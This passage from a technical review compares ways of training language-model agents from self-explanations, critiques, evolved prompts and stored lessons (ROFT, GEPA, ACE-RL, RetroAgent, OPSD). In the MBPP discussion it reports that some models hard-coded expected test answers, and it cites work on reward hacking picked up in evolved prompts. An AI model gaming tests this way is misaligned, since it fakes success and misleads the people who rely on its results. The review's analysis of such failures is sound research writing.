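ROFT also stops improving early. Its average reward on the training tasks peaked at 0.563 around update 18 and fell to 0.483 by update 40. Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations become repetitive as the model is trained on the same tasks again, after about 12 updates. GRPO's training reward kept rising, although its score on Verified had dropped by update 90. Light and colleagues report that combining the two methods, with an explanation after each GRPO attempt, is effective.

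### Learning from tasks with no successes

ROFT always has something to train on, because a failed attempt can be explained even if every other attempt at the task failed too. To test whether this helps, Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on one task each. The table shows the success rate during training, averaged over at least the last 1,024 attempts.

| Task | Successes in the first 64 attempts | Success rate after 40 updates |
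|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 0 | 1.75% |
| SymbiFlow | 0 | 3.29% |
| Django | 0 | 0.73% |
| Pylint | 2 | 12.00% |

The first batch would have given GRPO no learning signal on three of these tasks. But 64 failures don't show that the model can't solve a task. A model that solves a task 1.75% of the time will fail 64 times in a row with probability $0.9825^{64}$, or about 32%. At 3.29% the figure is 12%, and at 0.73% it is 63%. The untrained model might therefore have found some of these solutions at a similar rate with more attempts. Hübotter and colleagues tested this possibility for SDPO by sampling thousands of attempts from the unchanged model, and the same control would be just as useful here.

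SymbiFlow's rate kept rising, to 4.49% after 60 updates, while Django's had already peaked at 1.15%. The best evidence of learning comes from Pylint. A model with a 12% success rate would have about a 1% chance of getting two or fewer successes in 64 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. The loss included no reward, but GRPO could also have learned on this task.

Even a rate of 2% would be valuable to someone who needs one correct program and can run the tests. It could also give GRPO its first successes to reinforce. These experiments don't show whether explaining failures on many unsolved tasks makes a model better at new ones. The main training run doesn't test this, because all 767 of its tasks had at least one success.

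### Which actions become more likely

ROFT's loss doesn't include actions, so any effect on them is indirect. To measure that effect, Light and colleagues took 254 attempts by the untrained model and had GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, label each turn as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. They then checked whether training had made the words of each turn more likely. The table shows the percentage of turns where it did.

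| Training | Correct turns | Incorrect turns |
|---|---|---|
| ROFT, 10 updates | 32.4 | 21.2 |
| GRPO, 10 updates | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| ROFT, 40 updates | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 24.6 | 22.7 |

Light and colleagues interpret the gap between correct and incorrect turns as indirect credit assignment. ROFT separates the two better than GRPO, but both methods made most correct turns less likely by update 40, so ROFT mainly discouraged correct turns less often than incorrect ones. GRPO improved the agent about as much with almost no separation, which suggests that the measurement misses much of what makes an agent better. The gap may also arise because correct turns are more typical of the model. Comparing correct and incorrect turns that started out equally likely would rule this out.

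### Why explaining might change acting

Light and colleagues propose that explaining an attempt refines the model's understanding of it, and that correcting one assumption can affect many later decisions. This could plausibly happen because the model has to draw on its internal representation of the attempt to predict the explanation. Training can then change the weights that produce this representation, and the agent uses the same weights to choose its actions.

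The difficulty is that the model wrote the explanations itself, with the same record in its prompt. For text sampled from the current model, the average gradient of this loss is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose 60% of the model's explanations give the missing second renaming as the cause of the failure, and the other 40% give something else. About 60% of the training texts will then give the renaming as the cause. This matches the model's current behavior, so training on them shouldn't change it.

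ROFT departs from this slightly by sampling explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which favours likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, they are sampled roughly 61% and 39% of the time, and training moves the model towards those numbers. ROFT also discards explanations that run too long and uses some that were sampled from slightly outdated weights. But the main systematic effect is sharpening, which pushes the model towards whatever explanation it already prefers, whether or not it is right. Sharpening can help if the preferred explanation is usually correct, much as taking the most common of several answers helps.

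Sharpening fits several of the results. It predicts that explanations will become less varied, which they did, and that improvement will eventually stop. It also fits a test in which Light and colleagues removed the verdict and the final test output from the explanation prompt. The agent solved 246 of the 500 Verified tasks with or without that information. They suggest that the record already contains enough evidence, such as the results of tests the agent ran itself. They may be right, which would make ROFT useful where no reliable grader exists. But the score should also stay the same if the content of the feedback hardly mattered.

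The baselines also suggest that some of ROFT's 5-point gain may have little to do with explanations. One baseline trained the model on its own attempts, good and bad, without explanations, and reached 47.0% on Verified. ROFT solved 11 more tasks, a difference of less than one standard error. The baseline's attempts were sampled at a temperature of 1, so by the argument above they should have taught the model almost nothing at first, yet its score rose by 2.8 points. With critiques from an external teacher, GPT-6 Luna, the model reached only 46.0%, although a better-informed critic should help if the gain comes from the content of the explanations. ERL scored 45.6%. Light and colleagues attribute the weak results of ERL and the teacher's critiques to off-policy training text.

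In two further experiments, Light and colleagues examined the content of the explanations directly. They gave extra weight to certain tokens in the same 255 explanations for a single update, then tested each version with 640 attempts at the 64 training tasks.

| Tokens with extra weight | Change in success rate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | +3.8 | 2.1 |
| Evidence | +3.6 | 2.3 |
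| General lessons | +3.1 | 2.2 |
| Thinking | +0.9 | 2.2 |
| Tokens that draw most on the record | +4.1 | 2.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to the proposed route, but none of the changes reaches two standard errors. All the changes are also measured against the same model, so if that model did badly by chance, every row looks better than it should. The other experiment found that one update changed the model's predictions 3.45 times as much in its reasoning as in its tool calls. Almost any training would affect the reasoning more, because its wording is much freer than the format of a tool call.

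Asking for explanations of how to solve tasks faster made later attempts about 12% shorter, which is the best evidence that the content of the explanations matters. Sharpening alone wouldn't predict this, since it happens with either kind of explanation. ROFT most likely works through both sharpening and content. A simple test would be to train on explanations paired with the wrong attempts. If the agent improved just as much, its understanding of its own experience could not be the reason.

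### Predicting someone else's feedback

The zero-gradient problem disappears when the feedback comes from outside the model, because the model can't already predict it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B, answers a question, receives a critique from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and answers again. Once deployed, it must answer without a critique.

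They compared two ways of using the critiques, each added to reward training on both answers. One distils the revised answers, training the model to produce them from the question alone. As in ERL, this moves the benefit of the feedback into the first attempt, but failed revisions count too. Each revised answer $y_1$ gets the advantage

$$A = R(y_1) - \text{mean reward of the first answers}$$

GRPO would subtract the average reward of the revised answers instead. Suppose one of four first answers is correct and the critiques make all four revisions correct. GRPO's rule gives every revision an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues' rule gives each one an advantage of +0.75. When all the revisions are correct, that advantage is zero only if all the first answers were correct too.

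The other method trains the model to predict the critique of its answer. Like ROFT, it teaches the model to produce the evaluation, but it keeps the reward training. The table shows the percentage of first answers that are correct.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Distilling revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
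| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Math500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The first three tasks are logic and grid puzzles. In the "two answers" column, the model saw the critiques and earned rewards for its revisions, but wasn't trained to answer without them. On most tasks this was no better than ordinary GRPO. Both new methods did far better on two of the puzzles and slightly better in mathematics. On story writing, which a model scored from 1 to 10, distilling revisions scored 8.80, predicting critiques 8.40, and ordinary GRPO 6.83.

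The content of the critiques clearly mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, distillation worked much less well. A critique can also correct a model's bad habit when rewards don't, such as answering that every problem is impossible.

Their theory of why prediction helps starts from the fact that successes are rare. A model that succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of the reward gradient, or about 100 at a success rate of 1%. Even then, the successes may reveal only a few of the ways its internal representations should change. Critiques arrive after every attempt and can reveal others. The proof assumes a simplified model, a fixed set of attempts and sufficiently varied feedback.

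This is good evidence that learning to predict feedback can improve answers, but it is weak evidence for ROFT. The critic was almost thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain over GRPO comes from a stronger model's knowledge. ROFT's only new information is what the environment returned.

### Explaining why an expert's action was better

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, combined explanations with demonstrations. Their method needs no rewards, but it does need a set of expert attempts. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes a few actions of its own, and the environment shows what each would lead to. The model compares these outcomes with the expert's and writes an explanation, $c$, of why the expert's action, $a$, was better. It then learns to produce both from the situation $s$:

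$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum \log p_\theta(c, a \mid s)$$

For example, suppose a shopper wants a shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, while the model proposes a red one for $30. The model explains that the red shirt is over budget, a reason that applies to other purchases too. The training prompt, unlike ROFT's, leaves out the outcomes the model saw when it wrote the explanation, so the model has to learn to anticipate them.

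A variant skips the explanations and trains the model to predict the results of its own actions before training it to imitate the expert. The table compares both methods with plain imitation by the percentage of tasks Llama-3.1-8B solved. In TravelPlanner, the task is to produce itineraries that satisfy a list of constraints.

| Environment | Imitation | Predicting outcomes | Explanations and actions |
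|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

Explanations helped most on ScienceWorld and TravelPlanner, where the agent has to reason about long plans or several constraints. On ALFWorld and WebShop, predicting outcomes worked just as well, so the benefit there comes in large part from seeing what actions do rather than from explaining it.

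The explanations also have to be based on real outcomes. As a control, Zhang and colleagues had the model justify the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, as in STaR. Training on these justifications lowered the score on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0% and on ALFWorld from 80.5% to 74.2%, probably because some contained invented facts. ROFT's explanations follow a real attempt, but there is no expert action to check them against.

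Zhang and colleagues then continued training with GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld and a search task. Models that had first learned from explanations or outcomes performed better than those that had only imitated the expert, and models trained with GRPO alone performed worst. For an agent with some demonstrations available, explanations therefore look more useful as preparation for reward training than as a replacement for it.

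## Keeping the lessons in text: ACE-RL and prompt evolution

The methods described so far train an agent until it no longer needs its notes. The alternative is to keep the notes in the prompt. Reflexion did this, but it kept its latest notes whether or not they helped. Newer methods run the agent with each new note and use the result to decide which notes to keep.

### GEPA: evolving a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve the prompts of a model whose weights stay frozen. Their algorithm starts a pool with one simple prompt and repeats three steps:

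1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. A language model reads the attempts, their scores and any text feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. The new prompt runs on the same batch. If the average score rises, the algorithm scores the prompt on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. In step 1, it picks among prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a few tasks that no other prompt does. Always picking the current best prompt would keep the search refining a single idea. On four benchmarks, that approach raised the average score from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

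The evolved prompts contain substantive advice. One system answers HotpotQA questions by searching twice, and its original prompt for the second search did little more than name the inputs and output. The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the question is about the population of a region and the first search found only a parish, the model should search for the region.

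The table compares the scores of GEPA and GRPO on Qwen3-8B, in percent. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark. IFBench tests whether a model can follow precise instructions, HoVer whether it can check claims against several documents, and PUPA whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
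| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA's total budgets were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's, and it used most of each budget for validation.

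GEPA also had more information, since it used text feedback while GRPO used only scores. GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts is surprisingly small. Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when they trained all the model's weights. GEPA's largest gains came on the two search benchmarks, where a useful rule fits in a sentence. Competition mathematics is harder to improve with advice, and GRPO did better there, although six points on AIME is only about two of its 30 problems.

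Later work is less favourable to optimising prompts alone. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), whose third author is also GEPA's first author, states that optimising the prompt typically can't match the gains from training the weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the trained model. But reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls, so GEPA remains attractive when attempts are expensive or nobody can change the weights.

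### ACE-RL: training a model to write its own notes

GEPA never trains the model that writes the prompts. ACE-RL, the method that Kim and colleagues compared with ERL, does. It uses a fixed program, or harness, called Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which one model plays three roles:

- The **actor** attempts the task with a short list of tips, the playbook, in its prompt.
- The **reflector** reads the attempt and its result and writes down an insight.
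- The **curator** uses the insight to add, change or remove tips.

Each playbook belongs to a single task, starts empty and can hold up to 2,048 tokens. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to like all of this year's payments to and from its user's roommates, and it failed at first. The playbook then included instructions to look for payments in both directions and to confirm that every like had gone through. The agent's next three attempts succeeded.

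It is hard to tell who deserves the credit for such a success. The reflection may have been good, or the curator may have rescued a vague one, or the actor may have been lucky. ACE-RL therefore compares each output with others that the model wrote from the same input. For each task in a training step, it builds a small tree:

1. The actor makes four seed attempts with the current playbook.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random, and the reflector writes two reflections on it.
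3. The algorithm picks one reflection at random. The curator writes three edits based on that reflection and one based on the other.
4. The actor makes one fresh attempt with each of the four edited playbooks.

Suppose one seed attempt at the payments task succeeds, and the algorithm picks one of the three failures. Reflection A points out that the code missed payments from the roommates, while reflection B only advises more care. With invented results for the fresh attempts, the updates look like this:

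| Output | Reward | Comparison group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A1 | 1 | The three edits from A | +0.71 |
| Edit A2 | 0 | The three edits from A | −1.41 |
| Edit A3 | 1 | The three edits from A | +0.71 |
| Edit B1 | 0 | None | Not used |
| Reflection A | 0.67 | Both reflections | +1 |
| Reflection B | 0 | Both reflections | −1 |
| Each of the three successful attempts | 1 | All eight attempts | +1.29 |
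| Each of the five failed attempts | 0 | All eight attempts | −0.77 |

An edit's reward is the reward of the attempt that used it, and a reflection's reward is the average reward of its edits. Reflection A gets a positive advantage even though it describes a failure. The actor trains on the four seed attempts and the four fresh ones, so ACE-RL uses eight attempts per task, the same as the GRPO baseline. One update then trains the shared weights on all three roles.

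The algorithm saves the most successful edited playbook for the next time the task appears in training, if it did at least as well as the chosen seed attempt. Every third time the task comes up, the algorithm empties the playbook. This removes bad tips from early in training and gives the model practice at starting from nothing, as it must at test time.

The rewards for notes are noisy because each playbook gets only one attempt. If one edit gives the actor a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%, a single attempt with each will rank them correctly 36% of the time, reverse them 16% of the time and otherwise produce a tie. Dividing by the standard deviation also turns any difference between two reflections' rewards, however small, into +1 and −1. These errors should average out over many tasks, but they slow learning.

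Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler design with eight separate chains, each with an attempt, a reflection, an edit and a fresh attempt. Here, a reflection can score well just because it describes an attempt that nearly succeeded. The chains did worse on all four benchmarks at equal training compute, for example 0.526 against 0.667 on AppWorld. However, the two designs also differed in their prompts and actor training, so the grouping may not be the main reason for the gap.

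### ACE-RL's results against GRPO

At test time, ACE-RL makes three attempts in sequence and updates its playbook after each. The usual GRPO evaluation makes three independent attempts. Both are scored on their best attempt. Kim and colleagues also tested the GRPO-trained model in the ACE harness, where it had to write and use playbooks without having been trained to do so. The table shows average test rewards at equal training compute, and the error given for each lead is one standard error across the test tasks.

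| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO in the harness | ACE-RL | Lead over GRPO | Lead over GRPO in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.089 ± 0.015 | 0.037 ± 0.018 |
| MBPP | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.987 | 0.120 ± 0.026 | 0.167 ± 0.032 |
| AppWorld | 0.625 | 0.597 | 0.667 | 0.042 ± 0.041 | 0.070 ± 0.055 |
| MiniSWEBench | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.340 | 0.095 ± 0.034 | 0.080 ± 0.039 |

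ACE-RL scored higher than every other method, including ERL, on every benchmark, but its lead on AppWorld is within the noise. The GRPO model gained little from the harness except on Mastermind. On MBPP and AppWorld, the GRPO model scored lower with its own notes than with three independent tries, so a model that has learned only to act may do better by trying again without notes.

To separate the effect of better notes from that of better acting, Kim and colleagues reran the ACE-RL models but discarded every edit, so the same actor always started with an empty playbook. On MiniSWEBench, this lowered the score after three attempts by 0.090 ± 0.040, to about the level of GRPO, so almost all of ACE-RL's lead there comes from the notes. On AppWorld, the notes added 0.105 ± 0.041 after two attempts, though they measured this after more training than the equal-compute comparison allows.

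On MBPP the notes added only 0.010, because the model already solved nearly everything on its first attempt. The environment also shows the model the tests used to score it, and some of the model's programs hard-coded the expected answers. All the methods saw these tests, but ACE-RL's largest lead is still poor evidence for keeping lessons in text.

The notes helped less in long games of trial and error. On Mastermind, their benefit faded after three attempts, and after eight, the version without notes scored 0.016 higher, an insignificant difference. But on AppWorld, ACE-RL's lead over GRPO kept growing. After eight attempts, ACE-RL reached 0.81, while eight independent GRPO attempts reached 0.68.

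As in the comparison with ERL, each method had only one training run, on models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the measure of compute leaves out text generation. That omission favours ACE-RL, which generates reflections and edits as well as attempts.

The comparison also depends on the agent getting feedback between attempts. On MiniSWEBench, the reflector receives the official result, including how many tests passed. A developer who wants a bug fixed may have no such tests. Choosing the best of three independent attempts also requires a test, but only at the end, and the attempts can run at the same time.

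### RetroAgent: a bonus and a library of lessons

ACE-RL's playbooks help only with the task that produced them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, store lessons from all training tasks together and look them up for new ones. After each attempt, the model writes a lesson, predicts whether the attempt succeeded and estimates what fraction of the task it completed, $\phi$. This estimate becomes a bonus that the algorithm adds to the ordinary reward:

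$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi_x)$$

Here $\Phi_x$ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts achieved on task $x$. Suppose a WebShop agent finds the right shirt but buys the wrong colour, and the model rates the task 60% complete. If the best earlier group succeeded 25% of the time, the attempt gets a bonus of 0.35. Once a group has succeeded 75% of the time, the same attempt gets no bonus. The bonus can also give GRPO something to compare when every attempt fails, if the model can distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was never close.

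Half of the attempts in each training group get stored lessons in their prompts. To choose lessons, the algorithm scores each one by how similar its original task is to the current one, how often attempts that used it succeeded, and how rarely the algorithm has chosen it. The value of a lesson with success estimate $u$ and $n$ past uses, out of $N$ uses of all lessons, is

$$u + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

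With $N = 100$, a lesson with an estimate of 0.8 after 20 uses gets 1.28, while one with an estimate of 0.5 after two uses gets 2.02. If both come from equally similar tasks, the algorithm tries the second.

In one version of RetroAgent, the model reflects without special training. In the other, it also earns a reward for correctly predicting whether its attempt succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. It includes standard deviations for GRPO and the version with trained reflection.

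| Environment | GRPO | GiGPO | Untrained reflection | Trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.3 ± 4.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 95.6 ± 2.3 |
| WebShop | 66.9 ± 1.2 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 ± 1.6 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 11.2 ± 2.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 38.3 ± 3.4 |
| Minesweeper | 39.3 ± 2.7 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 48.2 ± 2.0 |

These gains are large and more trustworthy than most in this field because they come from repeated runs. With Llama-3.1-8B, both versions again beat GRPO in every environment, but training the reflections lowered the Sokoban score from 39.1% to 24.5%.

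The ablations on WebShop show that reflection accounts for only part of the improvement:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 ± 2.7 |
| Adding the bonus only | 79.7 ± 3.1 |
| Adding lessons only, chosen by similarity | 70.1 ± 5.5 |
| Adding lessons only, chosen by the full rule | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Adding both, untrained reflection | 78.9 ± 3.6 |
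| Adding both, trained reflection | 82.3 ± 1.6 |

Half of the total gain comes from changing how GRPO adds up rewards over an attempt, which is unrelated to reflection. Adding either the bonus or the lessons gains about four or five more points, but using both does no better than the bonus alone unless the model is also trained to reflect. Without that training, its reflections became less accurate as the agent improved.

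The agent did worse with lessons chosen only by similarity than with no lessons. The same few lessons kept coming up for similar tasks, and the agent relied on them whether or not they worked.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the stored lessons at test time. Success on WebShop fell from 82.3% to 77.1% when reflection was trained, and from 78.9% to 76.8% when it was not. Most of what the agent learned is therefore in its weights, but with trained reflection, about a third of its advantage over GRPO depends on the stored lessons.

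The paper's claim that short lessons work better than complete records of past attempts has weaker support. It rests partly on a comparison with EvolveR, which scored 17.6% on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues describe EvolveR as reusing raw attempts. But EvolveR's own paper, *From Interactions to Principles*, describes a system that condenses attempts into short principles, scores their usefulness and deletes the poor ones, so the low score must have some other cause.

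### Choosing between text and weights

An agent has to process a lesson in its prompt every time it runs. Over a million tasks, a 2,000-token note adds two billion tokens, although caching can reduce the compute this takes. Training takes a lot of compute, but only once, and an agent like ERL's then runs without this overhead. Lessons that the agent needs all the time are therefore better trained into the weights, while text suits those that few tasks need or that will soon be out of date.

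Lessons are easier to correct in text than in weights. When GEPA's prompts picked up unwanted behaviour, Biddulph and Carroll could reduce it by deleting the lines that described it, while the model kept legitimate improvements. Removing a habit from the weights requires more training, which may change other behaviour too.

Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effect, however. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to search for prompts that hurt performance but still stated the task correctly. One mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

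Unlike trained weights, text can also move directly from one model to another. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2%.

Transfer to new tasks is less reliable. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on two successive sets of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, much of it lessons about particular tasks, and the lessons from the first set hurt performance on later tasks. Retrieving only the relevant lessons can help. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* reports a 7.8% improvement on the agent benchmark Gaia2. Its method, also abbreviated ERL, does not change the model's weights. The paper finds that selective retrieval is essential and that general advice transfers better than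 examples of past attempts.

Whether an agent needs a retry depends on whether its notes come from the current task or from other tasks. ACE-RL's playbook is empty on the first attempt, so it can help only after the agent has failed and been told so. GEPA's prompts and RetroAgent's lessons come from other tasks and are available from the start, as is anything stored in the model's weights.

### Training both together

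A designer can also keep task-specific lessons in text and general skill in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues alternate between updating the two. Every six training steps, they use GEPA to evolve a set of four or eight prompts for the current model. During reinforcement learning, they split each group of attempts equally among those prompts, so GRPO-style advantages compare the prompts as well as the attempts.

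The combination reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting the output of code and a hard version of HoVer, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Its scores also seem to level off higher. Curves fitted to the training runs flatten at 47.4% for the combination and 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone on code, 49.2% and 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% and 17.3% on HoVer, though these figures depend partly on extrapolation.

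Because the prompts hold some of the lessons, the weights change less. At the same score, a model trained with the combined method diverged up to 70% less from the original than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. This left it better able to learn new tasks. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone was then trained on HoVer, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as the original model did.

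A prompt that scores higher can be worse to train with. In *P^2O* (2026), which also combines GEPA with weight training, a stronger model wrote prompts that scored 24.4% on average on hard mathematics problems, compared with 16.2% for prompts the trained model wrote itself. Training worked better with the trained model's own prompts, apparently because the model could learn the behaviour they produced.

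## When distilled hindsight makes a model worse

A prompt that improves the teacher's output can make that output worse to train on, because the student won't have the prompt. If the output depends on information the student can't get any other way, the student may learn to guess that information or to act as if the prompt were still there.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model trained with On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). OPSD is similar to SDPO, but its self-teacher reads a reference solution while scoring the student's attempt. One question asked whether the mean of a sample was within a dollar of the population mean. The trained model's prompt contained no reference solution, but the model wrote that the reference solution used nine values, and so assumed that the sample had nine prices. It then wrote that the reference solution's answer, "No",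 contradicted its own calculation.

The model mentioned a reference solution steadily more often over 100 training steps, while its accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. These mentions don't show that the model memorised any solutions. It may partly have picked up this way of talking from a teacher whose prompt always contained a reference solution.

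### Why the student can't match the teacher

Suppose a problem has two good solutions, one that starts by factorising and one that starts by substituting, and the teacher is equally likely to be given either. The teacher assigns 90% probability to the opening of the solution it is given and 10% to the other. The student is given neither solution, so the best it can do is assign 50% to each opening. The forward KL from teacher to student is then $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, whichever solution the teacher was given.

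Yang and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the student's distance from the teacher's average prediction over all the reference solutions $R$ the teacher might see. The other term is the information that $R$ carries about the next token $Y_t$, given the question $X$ and the text so far. This term is 0.37 in the example, and better reasoning can't reduce it. The student can lower its loss further only by learning which solution goes with which training question, which doesn't help on new questions.

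This may explain why accuracy rises before it falls. Early updates mostly move the student towards the teacher's average prediction, which is useful. Once it gets there, the remaining updates pull it towards the particular solution in each batch. These pulls average out to zero, but Yang and colleagues argue that they needn't cancel over a real training run. The theorem proves that the gap exists. It doesn't prove that the gap causes the decline, but that explanation is plausible and fits the timing.

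Training the student on less of the teacher's distribution didn't stop the leakage. Leakage was worst when the student trained only on the teacher's most likely token, which depends heavily on the solution. It was mildest when training adjusted only the student's most likely token, but leakage still increased.

### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues' remedy, RLSD, keeps GRPO's advantage $A$ and uses the teacher only to change its size for each token:

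$$w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = A\,\big(1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)\big)$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. In the program that used `set`, the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the self-teacher gave it 5%. If the attempt failed with $A = -1$, then $w_t = 10$, which clipping reduces to 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the token's advantage is −1.1. If the attempt had passed with $A = +1$, the token's advantage would be +0.9. The teacher can therefore never make a positive advantage negative, and it can change the advantage by at most 10%, the same limit as in GRSD.

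The experiments trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, for 200 steps. Its average score on five tests of visual reasoning was 51.5% before training, 52.5% with OPSD, 52.7% with SDPO, 53.9% with GRPO and 56.2% with RLSD. RLSD also beat GRPO trained for 400 steps. RLSD gave its teacher only the final answer, whereas OPSD gave its teacher full solutions from a much larger model.

The size of this gain is puzzling. Yang and colleagues lower $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0 over the first 50 steps, so according to the printed formula, RLSD is ordinary GRPO for the remaining 150 steps. An early adjustment of at most 10% would have to account for the whole gain, and the results have no error bars.

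The reward also doesn't fully control the direction of the update. It determines whether each token's advantage is positive or negative, but *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu et al., 2026) proves that reweighting tokens can still change the direction of the overall update. For example, changing two tokens' weights from 1 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.1 preserves both signs and the total weight, but the second token then contributes very little to the update. RLSD's clipping keeps this effect small.

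### Scores unrelated to success

Reweighting helps only if the teacher's scores are related to success. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on mathematics problems. For each attempt, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token scored high if it was more likely given the helpful explanation than given the wrong one.

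They averaged the scores over each attempt and measured how often a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing. On the AIME 2025 competition problems it was 0.505, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.483 to 0.524. A judge model with the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the necessary information was available, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

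One possible cause is that an explanation written about an attempt resembles that attempt, whether or not the attempt is correct. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues also scored attempts using explanations of other attempts at the same problem. Two versions of the test gave AUCs of 0.512 and 0.416, so the resemblance wasn't the main problem.

They then added the scores to the reward advantages in five different ways. All five versions finished between 24.2% and 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone. Every version kept the reward, but three added a token score of up to ±0.5, which can outweigh it. Nguyen and colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the others, so if six of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of $1 - 5/7 \approx +0.29$. A token in a successful attempt with a score of −0.5 then ends up at −0.21, so training discourages it even though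 the answer was right.

The same researchers found a much better signal on multiple-choice biology questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and showed the self-teacher the correct answer. The table shows results for 50 held-out questions.

| Mode | AUC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 0.924 | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| With thinking | 0.813 | 26.3 | 54.3 |

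Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the AUC before training on such scores. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but the evidence that AUC predicts success comes from two settings that also differ in model, task, hint and algorithm. A high AUC is also easier to get on multiple-choice questions, because a teacher given the answer will give a higher score to any attempt that states it. They also didn't run GRPO on biology, where SDPO had no clear advantage over GRPO in other experiments.

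### Gains that don't need the solution

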